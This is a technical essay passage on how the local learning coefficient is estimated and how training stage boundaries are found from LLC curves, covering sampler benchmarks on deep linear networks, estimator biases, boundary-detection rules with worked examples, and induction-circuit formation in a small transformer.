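A deep linear network is a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix, without the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks apply in between. Ten such layers compute nothing that a single matrix couldn't, since the ten matrices multiply out to one. But many different stacks have the same product, so the loss landscape is highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the weight settings that fit the data perfectly. For $N$ layers of equal width $d$ that have to learn a matrix of rank $r$ (one whose outputs vary in only $r$ independent directions), it comes to

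$$\lambda = \frac{r(2d-r)}{2} + \frac{(N+1)(d-r)^2}{4N},$$

plus a correction of at most $N/16$, which disappears when $N$ divides $d-r$. Take a width of 100 and a rank of 50. One layer has 10,000 weights and an LLC of 5,000, which is half the number of weights and therefore the maximum. Two layers have 20,000 weights and an LLC of 4,687.5. Ten layers have 100,000 weights and an LLC of only 4,437.5.

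The LLC can also differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. For example, a two-layer network of width 2 outputs zero whenever its second matrix is zero, but the LLC is 2 if the first matrix is invertible and 1.5 if the first matrix is also zero. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi showed how to calculate the LLC at any such setting.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark on these results. Lau and colleagues had already tested the estimator on deep linear networks, but they generated the weights at random and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's minimum, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at those weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead start from matrices of zeros and ones whose LLC they can calculate, then apply random invertible changes of coordinates to every layer, which makes the weights look more realistic without changing the LLC.

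The main tests use four classes of network, with roughly 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights and between 2 and 40 layers. The weights of every network are at the most degenerate settings, where Aoyagi's formula applies. Each estimate uses the last 5,000 steps of a single 50,000-step chain, with $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta$ of about 72,000. The tests cover five samplers. Three are plain SGLD and its versions based on RMSProp and Adam. The other two are stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) and a variant that adjusts the friction automatically (SGNHT). Both use momentum, which means each step keeps some of the motion of the step before.

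Hitchcock and Hoogland score a sampler by its relative error, $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$, so an error of 0.1 means that the estimate is 10 per cent too low. Every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size, but someone who doesn't know the true LLC can't tell which step size that is. It therefore matters more that a sampler is accurate over a wide range of step sizes, and the RMSProp and Adam versions had the widest ranges. Their estimates also varied less for a given average error. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and doubtful at 100,000.

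No theorem guarantees that these estimates are accurate. Existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume that the gradient grows no faster than in proportion to the distance travelled. The loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than this and the proofs do not apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the accuracy of the local estimates as an unexplained empirical fact.

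### Errors at more and less degenerate points

In a second test, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the most degenerate settings with randomly chosen, typically less degenerate ones. They used much smaller networks, with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the true LLC at an arbitrary setting means solving a long series of optimisation problems. They tuned each sampler's step size for the best average accuracy.

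| Sampler | Most degenerate settings | Less degenerate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | too low, with a wide scatter | accurate |
| RMSProp version | at most slightly too high | consistently too high, with less scatter |
| Adam version | slightly too high | consistently too high, with less scatter |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | about right on average | about right, with less scatter |

A larger step size didn't fix the low estimates of plain SGLD and caused more numerical failures. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the high estimates of the RMSProp and Adam versions. The two momentum samplers did best overall in this test, although the RMSProp and Adam versions did better at the most degenerate settings of large networks. Nobody knows which sampler is best at the less degenerate settings of large networks, where the true values can't be obtained.

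Deep linear networks also lack a kind of degeneracy that real networks may have. Their LLC is always half the codimension of the zero-loss set, or half the number of independent directions that lead away from it. In general, this is only an upper bound. For the loss $w^4$, half the codimension is 1/2 but the LLC is 1/4. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well samplers measure the slow, quartic rises in loss that make the LLC smaller than half the codimension.

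### Exact values and bounds for nonlinear networks

Aoyagi has also derived exact values or bounds for several networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) extends the bounds to a broad class of smooth nonlinearities, at parameter settings where some hidden units are redundant.

Suppose a network has one input, one output and four tanh hidden units, and there is nothing in the data to learn, so all four units are redundant. The power series of tanh, with terms in $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and so on, gives an upper bound on the LLC at the point where all eight weights are zero. To find it, we add the powers 1, 3, 5, ... in order while the total is no more than the number of input weights, using at most one term per output weight. The LLC is at most half the number of terms added. Here 1 + 3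 = 4, so two terms fit and the LLC is at most 1, whereas eight weights with no degeneracy would give 4. With nine hidden units, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, so three terms fit and the bound is 1.5.

The bound equals the known exact values when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are two or more. It is useful for checking estimates, because a correct estimate at one of these settings can't be far above the bound.

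*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives a formula for the LLC of networks that square the value of each hidden unit and learn to add numbers modulo a prime $p$. With $K$ hidden units, a typical solution late in training has an LLC of $K(3p-1)/2$. In experiments, the final estimate rose linearly with both $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test because half the number of weights, $3pK/2$, also rises linearly with both. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the formula gives 80,896 and half the number of weights is 81,408. The researchers compared only the scaling because the absolute size of their estimates depended on the sampler's settings.

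### Why the order of the estimates matters most

Finding boundaries depends on where the LLC curve is flat, not on its height. If every estimate were 30 per cent too low, the curve would still be flat in the same places. The same is true of any error that depends only on the LLC, as long as a higher LLC always gives a higher estimate.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured the order preservation rate, which is how often the network with the higher LLC got the higher estimate, across all pairs of networks in a class. Guessing would be right half the time. In the larger classes, the RMSProp and Adam versions had the best rates over the widest range of step sizes. They also reached good rates at step sizes too small for accurate values, so inaccurate estimates may still rank networks correctly.

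Ranking these networks is easier than ranking checkpoints because their LLCs differ more. In the class with 10 million weights, the widths run from 500 to 2,000, and by Aoyagi's formula the LLCs differ by more than a factor of ten. The LLCs of neighbouring checkpoints in one run may differ by a few per cent or less, so a high rate on the benchmark is little evidence that the estimates can rank them correctly.

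An error that depends on the kind of point, as in the table above, could distort the LLC curve. Suppose plain SGLD is accurate at first, but the network then moves to a region where SGLD underestimates the LLC by 10 per cent. If the true LLC rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the estimate goes from 1,000 to 990, and a real transition looks like a plateau. If the true LLC stays at 1,000, the estimate falls to 900, and the curve shows a transition that never happened. The RMSProp version could cause the same problem by overestimating at first and being accurate later. Nobody has shown that this happens in a real training run, but the benchmark results don't rule it out because the benchmark's networks aren't trained.

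Theory also predicts one such error. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* includes a derivation of the estimate for large $n\beta$ that keeps the next term:

$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - \frac{m-1}{\ln(n\beta)},$$

where $m$ is the multiplicity. For the loss $a^2b^2$, with an LLC of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2, the estimate at $n\beta = 10{,}000$ is only about 0.4. The error shrinks very slowly as $n\beta$ grows. The paper's remedy is to repeat the estimate at several values of $n\beta$, plot the results against $1/\ln(n\beta)$ and extend the line to zero, which multiplies the cost. The correction is minor when the LLC is in the hundreds and the multiplicity is small.

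### Checkpoints that are not minima

The main theoretical objection to LLC curves, mentioned earlier, is that mid-training checkpoints are rarely at a local minimum and so have no LLC. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what the estimator returns in the simplest case, a loss that is a plain slope with no curvature. If the gradient is $g$, the answer is

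$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

The estimate is negative, and its size depends on $\gamma$ and $n\beta$. For a gradient of length 0.5, it is about −1.2 with $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 21.7$, about −118 with $\gamma = 1$ and the same $n\beta$, and about −13 million with $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 72{,}000$. Cai concludes that away from a minimum the usual number measures how the loss responds at one particular scale and does not estimate the LLC.

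Real loss landscapes also curve, so the loss eventually stops falling. If the pull toward the checkpoint is weak and there is a minimum nearby, the sampler moves down to it, and the estimate is roughly the LLC of that minimum less $n\beta$ times the difference in loss. For a checkpoint whose loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the estimate would be 0.2 too low at $n\beta = 21.7$ and 720 too low at $n\beta = 72{,}000$.

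Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimator works in practice. Lau and colleagues found that it gave the right coefficient for networks trained by gradient descent, which stops near a minimum but not exactly at one. Chen and colleagues got sensible curves throughout training in their small network. Hoogland and colleagues also got stable, repeatable estimates in their own transformers. For the regression model, the standard deviation between random seeds averaged 4.2 over training, much less than the spread between individual chains.

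Stable, repeatable estimates can still be wrong. Cai's formula suggests that they may be stable partly because a strong pull and a small $n\beta$ shrink the slope's contribution. This steadies the estimate but is not evidence that the rest of it measures degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the estimator may give the LLC of a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the current weights.

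In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) make this idea more precise. They describe a language as a table of probabilities, for example with one row for each word and one column for each word that might follow it. A standard decomposition splits the table into a sum of patterns, called modes, ordered by size. A large mode might be a broad grammatical pattern, and a small one might be a particular surname that follows a particular first name. Removing the small modes leaves a simplified language, called the effective distribution.

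Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The main assumption is that the network's gradients barely respond to these small modes. The estimates then describe the loss landscape for an effective distribution, which is the data distribution without the small modes. A checkpoint that hasn't learned the rare patterns isn't at a minimum of the real loss, but it may be at or near a minimum of the loss on the effective distribution, where the LLC does exist. The result doesn't show that any particular checkpoint is at such a minimum. It does imply that a network can learn rare patterns without visibly changing the LLC curve, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that the network isn't learning.

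Another way to avoid the objection is to change the loss. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses a loss that measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the checkpoint's. This difference is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The drawback is that the estimate now describes how freely the weights can vary without changing the network's predictions, including its wrong ones.

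Cai studies a version that doesn't need the starting loss. Near a minimum, the variance of the samples' excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance also estimates the LLC. The slope problem remains, because the plain slope above now gives the same number with a positive sign. This version also has a new problem, because the loss varies from batch to batch even with fixed weights, and this noise inflates the variance. Cai measures the noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, and subtracts it.

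In five training runs of a small classifier of handwritten digits, the corrected measure fell until the middle of training and then rose. The uncorrected measure fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected measure. A low point on the curve counts as a stage boundary, so the noise had hidden a boundary. The usual estimator uses an average, in which batch noise largely cancels, so this result doesn't show that published LLC curves have the same fault.

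The theory assumes independent examples, but a transformer's loss combines predictions from overlapping parts of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues checked the effect of this smaller mismatch by repeating the estimates with a loss that meets the assumption. The estimates kept the same order and nearly the same values, except at the final checkpoint, where the usual loss gave a higher value.

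### The effective sample size as a resolution setting

The estimator measures degeneracy at a loss scale of about $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)$. For a language model with an LLC estimate of 20, the samples at $n\beta = 21.7$ have an average loss 0.92 higher than the checkpoint's. They typically give the correct next word about 40 per cent of the probability that the checkpoint gives it. At $n\beta = 72{,}000$, the same estimate would correspond to an excess loss of 0.0003.

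Chen and Murfet call the inverse temperature a resolution dial because a low $n\beta$ blurs the structure that comes from rare patterns in the data and a high $n\beta$ reveals it. But the slope term in Cai's formula grows with the square of $n\beta$, so raising $n\beta$ also distorts the estimate more at checkpoints far from a minimum. A transition may be visible at one setting and absent at another, and neither setting gives the correct curve in general.

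### How the estimate depends on the pull towards the checkpoint

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* reports an experiment in which the researchers took one trained network and varied only the localisation strength $\gamma$ and the sampler's step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and their relation to $\gamma$ was log-linear (a straight line on a logarithmic scale). The researchers concluded that estimates are difficult to compare exactly with theoretical values, and that comparing estimates with each other requires identical settings.

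The earlier formula for the effect of the pull on a single weight helps to explain this. Ji and colleagues give its general form for a quadratic loss with curvature $\mu_i$ in the $i$-th independent direction:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}.$$

The estimate is a soft count of the directions whose curvature is above a threshold, $\gamma/(n\beta)$. A direction exactly at the threshold contributes 1/4. The threshold is about 4.6 with the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, and about 0.0003 with those of Carroll and colleagues, if the sampling chains run long enough for such a weak localizing term to affect them. When every direction is far below the threshold, doubling $\gamma$ roughly halves the estimate.

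Keeping $\gamma$ fixed along a checkpoint series is necessary but not enough. Suppose a thousand directions have a curvature of 4.6 and further training doubles it. At a threshold of 4.6, each direction's contribution rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the estimate rises by about 83, although the true LLC stays at 500. A rising curve may therefore reflect steeper directions as well as less degeneracy.

Some evidence suggests that steepness isn't the whole explanation. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, two measures of steepness, the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalues, began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC estimate was still rising. But both measures depend mostly on the few steepest directions. A soft count depends on how many directions cross the threshold, so it could move differently from the trace even in a purely quadratic landscape.

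Ji and colleagues also found that no choice of $\gamma$ worked well in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When $\gamma$ was large enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the samples, which reproduced the bell-shaped prior.

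A rough calculation suggests that small models have the same problem. A weight that the loss doesn't constrain moves by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, or 0.1 at $\gamma = 100$. Common ways of initialising a network with a width of 256, like the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, give weights of about 0.06. Limiting the movement to a tenth of that would require a $\gamma$ of about 26,000. At $n\beta = 21.7$, only directions with a curvature above 1,200 would then contribute much to the estimate, which would be close to zero for almost any network. Raising $n\beta$ to 72,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.4, but a gradient of length 0.1 would then lower the estimate by about 2,000.

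Ji and colleagues avoid the slope by using their modified loss, and they keep the samples in a region where the network's predictions don't change. They find that when a sampler leaves this region, its estimate reflects the quartic part of the loss as well as the curvature. If this is also true of smaller models, the part of the estimate that a count of steep directions would miss comes from weights at which the network behaves differently from the checkpoint.

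## Finding stage boundaries in the curve

The estimates from a series of checkpoints form a curve of points, each with its own error, and finding a boundary means deciding where the curve is flat. Hoogland and colleagues use a fixed rule for this, so the boundaries don't depend on who is looking at the plot.

They first smooth the points by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes the curve has similar values at nearby times and treats the remaining scatter as noise. They then calculate the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step $t$, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. The stage boundaries are the checkpoints where this slope is zero.

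At a peak or a trough, the slope passes through zero as it changes sign. But a curve can also rise, pause and rise again, and the slope during the pause may come close to zero without reaching it. Hoogland and colleagues therefore accept a point as a boundary if its slope is within a set tolerance of zero and the slope's absolute value is at a local minimum. Without the second condition, several neighbouring checkpoints in one slow stretch would all count as boundaries.

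The rule gave four boundaries in each of the two main transformers. The table shows how much the LLC estimate changed during the transitions before and after each boundary.

| Model | Boundary (step) | Change before | Change after | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 900 | +26.4 | +22.5 | pause |
| Language model | 6,500 | +22.5 | −1.57 | peak |
| Language model | 8,500 | −1.57 | +8.62 | trough |
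| Language model | 17,000 | +8.62 | +1.77 | pause |
| Regression model | 1,000 | +21.4 | +149 | pause |
| Regression model | 40,000 | +149 | −12.3 | peak |
| Regression model | 126,000 | −12.3 | −44.1 | pause |
| Regression model | 320,000 | −44.1 | +3.56 | trough |

Half of the eight boundaries are pauses, so they can depend on the choice of tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues say only that the tolerance is small. They list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to differentiate with respect to $t$ or $\log t$. They write that the rule needs no further human judgement once these are fixed. The sampler settings belong on the list too, because they can move a boundary.

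### Slopes per step and slopes in log time

The slope in log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number:

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}.$$

Since $t$ is positive, the two slopes are zero at the same steps, so the curve's peaks and troughs are in the same places whichever slope we use.

A slope per step that is only close to zero may not be close to zero in log time, because the slope in log time is $t$ times the slope per step, and $t$ grows during training. Suppose the LLC estimate rises by 10 each time $\ln t$ increases by 1. This curve climbs steadily in log time, but its slope per step is $10/t$, which drops below 0.005 after step 2,000. With a tolerance of 0.005 per step, all later training would look flat.

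The flattest point of a pause also moves earlier when the curve is plotted against log time. The slope in log time is the slope per step multiplied by $t$. Where the slope per step is smallest, this product is already increasing, so it reached its minimum earlier. Two researchers with the same estimates can therefore date the same pause differently if one uses steps and the other uses log time.

### A worked example

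Suppose we have eight checkpoints, each at twice the step of the one before, with these LLC estimates:

| Step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate | 20 | 32 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 60 | 75 | 76 |

Each gap is one doubling of the step number, so the slope per doubling is the difference between neighbouring estimates. (Dividing by $\ln 2$ would turn it into a slope with respect to $\ln t$, which changes the numbers by the same factor everywhere.)

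| Gap between checkpoints | Slope per doubling | Slope per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 200 to 400 | 9 | 0.045 |
| 400 to 800 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 1 | 0.00125 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 17 | 0.0106 |
| 3,200 to 6,400 | 15 | 0.0047 |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 1 | 0.00016 |

No slope is negative, so the curve has no peaks or troughs, and any boundaries we find depend on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 per doubling, three gaps count as flat. The two between steps 400 and 1,600 are adjacent and equally flat, so we treat them as one plateau and place a boundary somewhere between those steps. The last gap is also flat, but the curve ends there, so it could be the end of the network's development or a pause before a further rise. We would need to train the network for longer to find out.

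If slopes are measured per step with a tolerance of 0.005, the gap from 3,200 to 6,400 is within the tolerance, although the estimate rises by 15 there, nearly the fastest rise per doubling in the series. The local-minimum condition removes this false plateau because the slope in the next gap is lower still. It also removes the gap from 400 to 800, whose slope is twice that of the following gap. The boundary is then between 800 and 1,600, later than when slopes are measured in log time.

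The worked example uses unsmoothed estimates. If we replace each estimate with the average of itself and its two neighbours, as a crude substitute for a Gaussian process, the slopes per doubling from step 200 to step 6,400 become 7.3, 3.7, 6.3, 11 and 11. The slope is still smallest between steps 400 and 800, but at 3.7 it exceeds the tolerance, so the boundary disappears. Strong smoothing can therefore erase a short plateau by averaging it with the rises on both sides.

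### Adding noise

Real estimates have errors. Suppose the errors in these eight are independent, with a standard deviation of 2. The slope per doubling is a difference of two estimates, so its error has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8. The rises of 9, 12, 15 and 17 are still clear, but where the estimated slope is 1, the true change could be anything from a moderate fall to a moderate rise.

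If we repeated all the estimates many times, each gap between steps 400 and 1,600 would show a fall about 36 per cent of the time, and at least one gap would show a fall in about two repetitions out of three. Each fall turns the pause into a peak followed by a trough, adding a boundary and a transition in which the LLC estimate appears to fall. This is the main reason to smooth the curve before looking for zeros in its slope. Averaging over three neighbours cuts the noise in the slope from 2.8 to 0.9, with the drawback already described. A tolerance narrower than the noise doesn't help, because a gap with a true slope of 1 would pass a tolerance of 2 only about half the time.

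We can locate the plateau more reliably than we can determine its shape. In about 99 of 100 repetitions, the flattest gap between checkpoints, excluding the last gap, lies between steps 400 and 1,600. It is about equally likely to come before or after step 800, so we should report the boundary as "between steps 400 and 1,600", not as "step 800". The spacing of the saved checkpoints also limits the precision of this interval. The estimate rose by 9 between steps 200 and 400, but it could have finished rising by step 300, and the plateau could have started there.

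Errors can be larger than 2. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports an estimate of 28.4 ± 5.7 for the first phase of training, across 25 runs of a small network that learns to find the shortest path across a grid. The spread comes from differences between the networks as well as sampler noise, so it probably overstates the error of one estimate. If the errors in the worked example were that large, a slope would have a standard deviation of about 8. Neither the rise of 12 nor the rise of 9 would then stand out from the noise on its own, and we could not say when the plateau began.

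Noise also makes the published boundaries less certain. In the regression model, the standard deviation of 4.2 between seeds given earlier implies a standard deviation of about 5.9 for the difference between two independent estimates, which is larger than the change of +3.56 after step 320,000. In the language model, the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 depend on a fall of only 1.57 between them. Checkpoints every 100 steps give 21 estimates over this stretch. If each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, a straight line fitted to them would show a fall of 1.6 with a standard error of 1.4, which is barely distinguishable from no fall. Hoogland and colleagues used a shared random seed, which removes part of the error. Their repetitions with new initial weights and a new order of training data are stronger evidence, since the fall appeared in all five training runs.

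### Calculating an interval

For a real series with many checkpoints, the simplest way to get an interval for a boundary is to apply the boundary rule to many plausible versions of the curve, such as posterior draws from a fitted Gaussian process. We record the boundary's position in each draw and report the range that contains 95 per cent of the positions.

*Bayesian Inference for Stationary Points in Gaussian Process Regression Models* (2020), which studies the peaks and troughs of brain signals, describes this approach and its main difficulty. Different draws can have different numbers of zeros, so it may be unclear which zeros correspond to the same boundary. The paper's own method instead builds a zero slope into the model and calculates a probability distribution for its position. On 100 simulated data sets with two true turning points, the average 95 per cent intervals were about 0.30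 and 0.32 wide, on a curve that ran from 0 to 2. The method also gave a little probability to false turning points at both ends of the data, so an apparent plateau at the last checkpoint of a training run may also be false.

It's also useful to report how often a boundary appears in the draws. *Gaussian Process Differential Ensembles for Joint Inference on Curves, Derivatives, and Integrals* (2026) reports a similar figure for measurements from motorcycle crashes. The probability that the motion would soon reverse was highest at about 20 milliseconds, where 61 per cent of the draws showed a reversal. For an LLC curve, the corresponding figure would be the share of draws in which the estimate decreases between two boundaries.

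Formulas for intervals also exist, as in *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for Local Extrema of Functions* (2021), but they work only for peaks and troughs. Near a peak at $t_m$, the slope is roughly $f''(t_m)(t-t_m)$, where $f''$ is the second derivative of the curve. An error of $\delta$ in the slope therefore moves the zero by about $\delta/f''(t_m)$, so broad peaks are harder to locate than sharp ones. At the flattest point of a pause, the second derivative is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so we can't use it for half of the boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found. For these we have to apply the rule, including its tolerance, to the draws.

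*Stationary Point Constrained Inference via Diffeomorphisms* (2025) describes a newer method that bends a template curve with a given number of stationary points until it fits the data. Its tests include coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true stationary point. Coverage is also a good check for LLC curves. We can simulate a curve with a known plateau, add realistic noise, and count how often the interval contains the plateau.

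All of these intervals cover only the random error of the estimates, not errors that affect the whole curve, such as those from a strong pull towards the checkpoint.

### How far apart the checkpoints should be

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely any analysis can place a boundary. For example, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses the inertia coefficient rather than the local learning coefficient, and reports a sharp drop between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The drop could have taken ten steps or two hundred, and it could have come at either end of the gap.

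A plateau also has to last long enough to contain at least two checkpoints, because we need two to measure a flat slope. It is certain to contain two only if it lasts as long as two gaps between checkpoints. If each checkpoint is at twice the step of the one before, that means the plateau must span a factor of four in training time, for example from step 400 to step 1,600. Shorter plateaus may go unnoticed. In the worked example, a pause from step 2,800 to step 3,600 would contain only one checkpoint, and the estimates would look like a steady rise.

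Log-spaced checkpoints suit training because the model usually changes quickly at first and slowly later. Covering steps 100 to 12,800 with a checkpoint every 100 steps takes 128 checkpoints. Saving four per doubling of the step count takes 29, and these are less than 100 steps apart until about step 500. For their regression model, Hoogland and colleagues combined 100 checkpoints spaced evenly over 500,000 steps with 90 spaced logarithmically. The even ones are 5,000 steps apart, so alone they would have missed the boundary at step 1,000. If the logarithmic ones start at step 1, each comes about 16 per cent later than the one before, and they are closer together than the even ones until about step 31,000.

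Sampling usually takes much more compute than saving a checkpoint, so it makes sense to save many checkpoints and estimate the LLC at only some of them. Hoogland and colleagues saved 5,000 checkpoints of their language model, one every 10 steps, and used every tenth one for most of their analysis. At four bytes per weight, all 5,000 take up about 67 gigabytes. Saving that many for a model with a billion weights would take about 20 terabytes, so large models need a schedule with fewer checkpoints.

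If the checkpoints are too sparse, we can restart training from one of them and save more often. In the worked example, we would restart at step 400 and save four times per doubling of the step count until step 1,600, which adds checkpoints at about steps 476, 566, 673, 951, 1,131 and 1,345. We need to restore the optimiser's internal state and the original data order as well as the weights, or the new checkpoints will come from a slightly different training run.

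Going back for closer checkpoints is worthwhile if the interval contains two events we want to separate, or if the estimate rises so much in one gap that a pause could be hidden there. It is less useful when noise is the main problem. The slope between neighbours becomes noisier because the error of 2.8 in their difference is spread over a shorter interval, and at four checkpoints per doubling it amounts to about 11 per doubling. Fitting a line to all nine points between steps 400 and 1,600 gives a standard error of 1.0 for the slope, compared with 1.4 for the original three, which is a small gain for three times as many estimates.

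Saving checkpoints more often would not have helped at the end of the language model's training. At step 17,000, checkpoints 100 steps apart differ by only 0.6 per cent in step number. The last transition split in two in three of Hoogland and colleagues' five training runs, but they drew no conclusion about whether it contained further boundaries because the estimates are noisy late in training. They used their own judgement here, although their rule for finding boundaries was supposed to make that unnecessary.

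### A boundary that moved

The best-documented example of a boundary that depends on the sampler comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They took the same language model and estimated its LLC again, this time measuring the loss on a range of other texts, including children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, foreign languages and computer code. They also raised the effective sample size $n\beta$ from 23 to 30. (The earlier value was 21.7 by the rule that Hoogland and colleagues give.)

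Most of the curves kept the same overall shape, but the transition with the small fall changed. On some texts, such as the scientific abstracts, it ran from step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. On the children's stories, the foreign languages and the code, the fall flattened out. When a fall flattens completely, the peak and the trough at its ends merge into a single pause, so the curve has one fewer boundary.

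Wang and colleagues think the change in $n\beta$ is a more likely cause than the change in texts. This is plausible because $n\beta$ sets the resolution. However, they changed the texts and the sampler settings together. They also ran 4 chains per checkpoint instead of the original 20, which would make a small fall harder to see. An estimate on the original training text with only $n\beta$ changed would show whether $n\beta$ was the cause.

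Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different random seeds and report that some runs have no falling transition. Hoogland and colleagues found one in all five of their models. The models or the sampler settings could explain the difference. Either way, the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are less certain than the one at step 900, which separates two rises of more than 20. A cautious report would place the peak between steps 5,500 and 6,500 and the trough between steps 8,000 and 8,500, and add that some settings and some runs show neither.

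### Reporting a boundary

A reader can check a boundary only if the report includes the choices behind it. At a minimum, it should give:

- the interval in training steps, and whether the curve has a peak, a trough or a pause there;
- the change in the LLC estimate on each side, with the standard deviation of the estimates;
- the steps of the checkpoints used, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the slope is per step or in log time;
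- the sampler settings, with the position of the boundary for at least one other value of $n\beta$;
- the number of sampler seeds and, separately, the number of training runs, with the number of runs in which the boundary appeared.

Rerunning the sampler with new seeds tests only the estimates. Retraining from new initial weights shows whether other networks with the same architecture and data go through the same pause.

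## What the boundaries coincided with in two small transformers

The boundary rule will find plateaus in almost any uneven curve. These plateaus mark stages of development only if other measurements of the network also change from one plateau to the next. Hoogland and colleagues tested this on two small transformers by tracking each network's predictions and internal structure at the same checkpoints where they estimated the LLC.

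### The language model

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The language model has two layers of eight heads and lacks the blocks that most transformers use to process each position separately. It has 3.36 million weights and was trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text.

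Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found an induction circuit in such models, which completes sequences that have already appeared in the text. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came just before, so the position of "urs" stores "D". When "D" comes up again, an induction head in the second layer finds that position and raises the probability of "urs".

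| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions came close to the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | The model began to use position and learned common short sequences |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed |
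| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

The evidence for the first row is the bigram score, where a bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams in the training data and calculated the cross-entropy between those frequencies and the model's predictions at 5,000 positions. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the frequencies themselves. The model came closest to it around step 900, when its score was 0.3 higher. On a geometric average, the model then gave the next token about 74 per cent of the probability that the bigram frequencies would give it.

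The positional embedding is a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in a text, and it gives the heads information about word order. To find out when the model started using it, Hoogland and colleagues set it to zero at each checkpoint and measured the loss again. Before step 900 this made a negligible difference at all 13 positions they checked, and after that it raised the loss by a steadily growing amount. By step 6,400 the vectors lay almost along a line, with 94.2 per cent of their variance in one direction, compared with about 61 per cent for a random walk. This arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

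Heads need that ability to predict common sequences of three or four tokens. The n-gram score measures how well the model predicts such sequences. It is the loss at the $n$th token of ordinary text divided by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common $n$-token sequences. The ratio separates progress on these sequences from a general improvement in using context. The sequences are strings that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but several tokens in this model's vocabulary of 5,000. "Linux", for example, is three tokens. The scores for three and four tokens improved greatly between steps 900 and 6,500.

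For the induction circuit, Hoogland and colleagues used random token sequences, in which a head cannot rely on familiar phrases. The previous-token matching score is the attention that a head at the last token gives to the token before it, averaged over 10,000 sequences. It rose between steps 6,500 and 17,000 for the two first-layer heads that end up in the circuit. The prefix-matching score uses sequences in which a token A appears twice, the first time followed by B, and measures how much a head at the second A attends back to the first. It rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000 for two second-layer heads. (An induction head should attend to B, as Wang and colleagues describe for the same two heads, so anyone reproducing this score should check which position the code uses.)

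The in-context learning score also fell between steps 8,500 and 17,000. It is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 100,000 texts, so a more negative score means the model benefits more from the additional context, not necessarily that its overall loss is lower.

### The regression model

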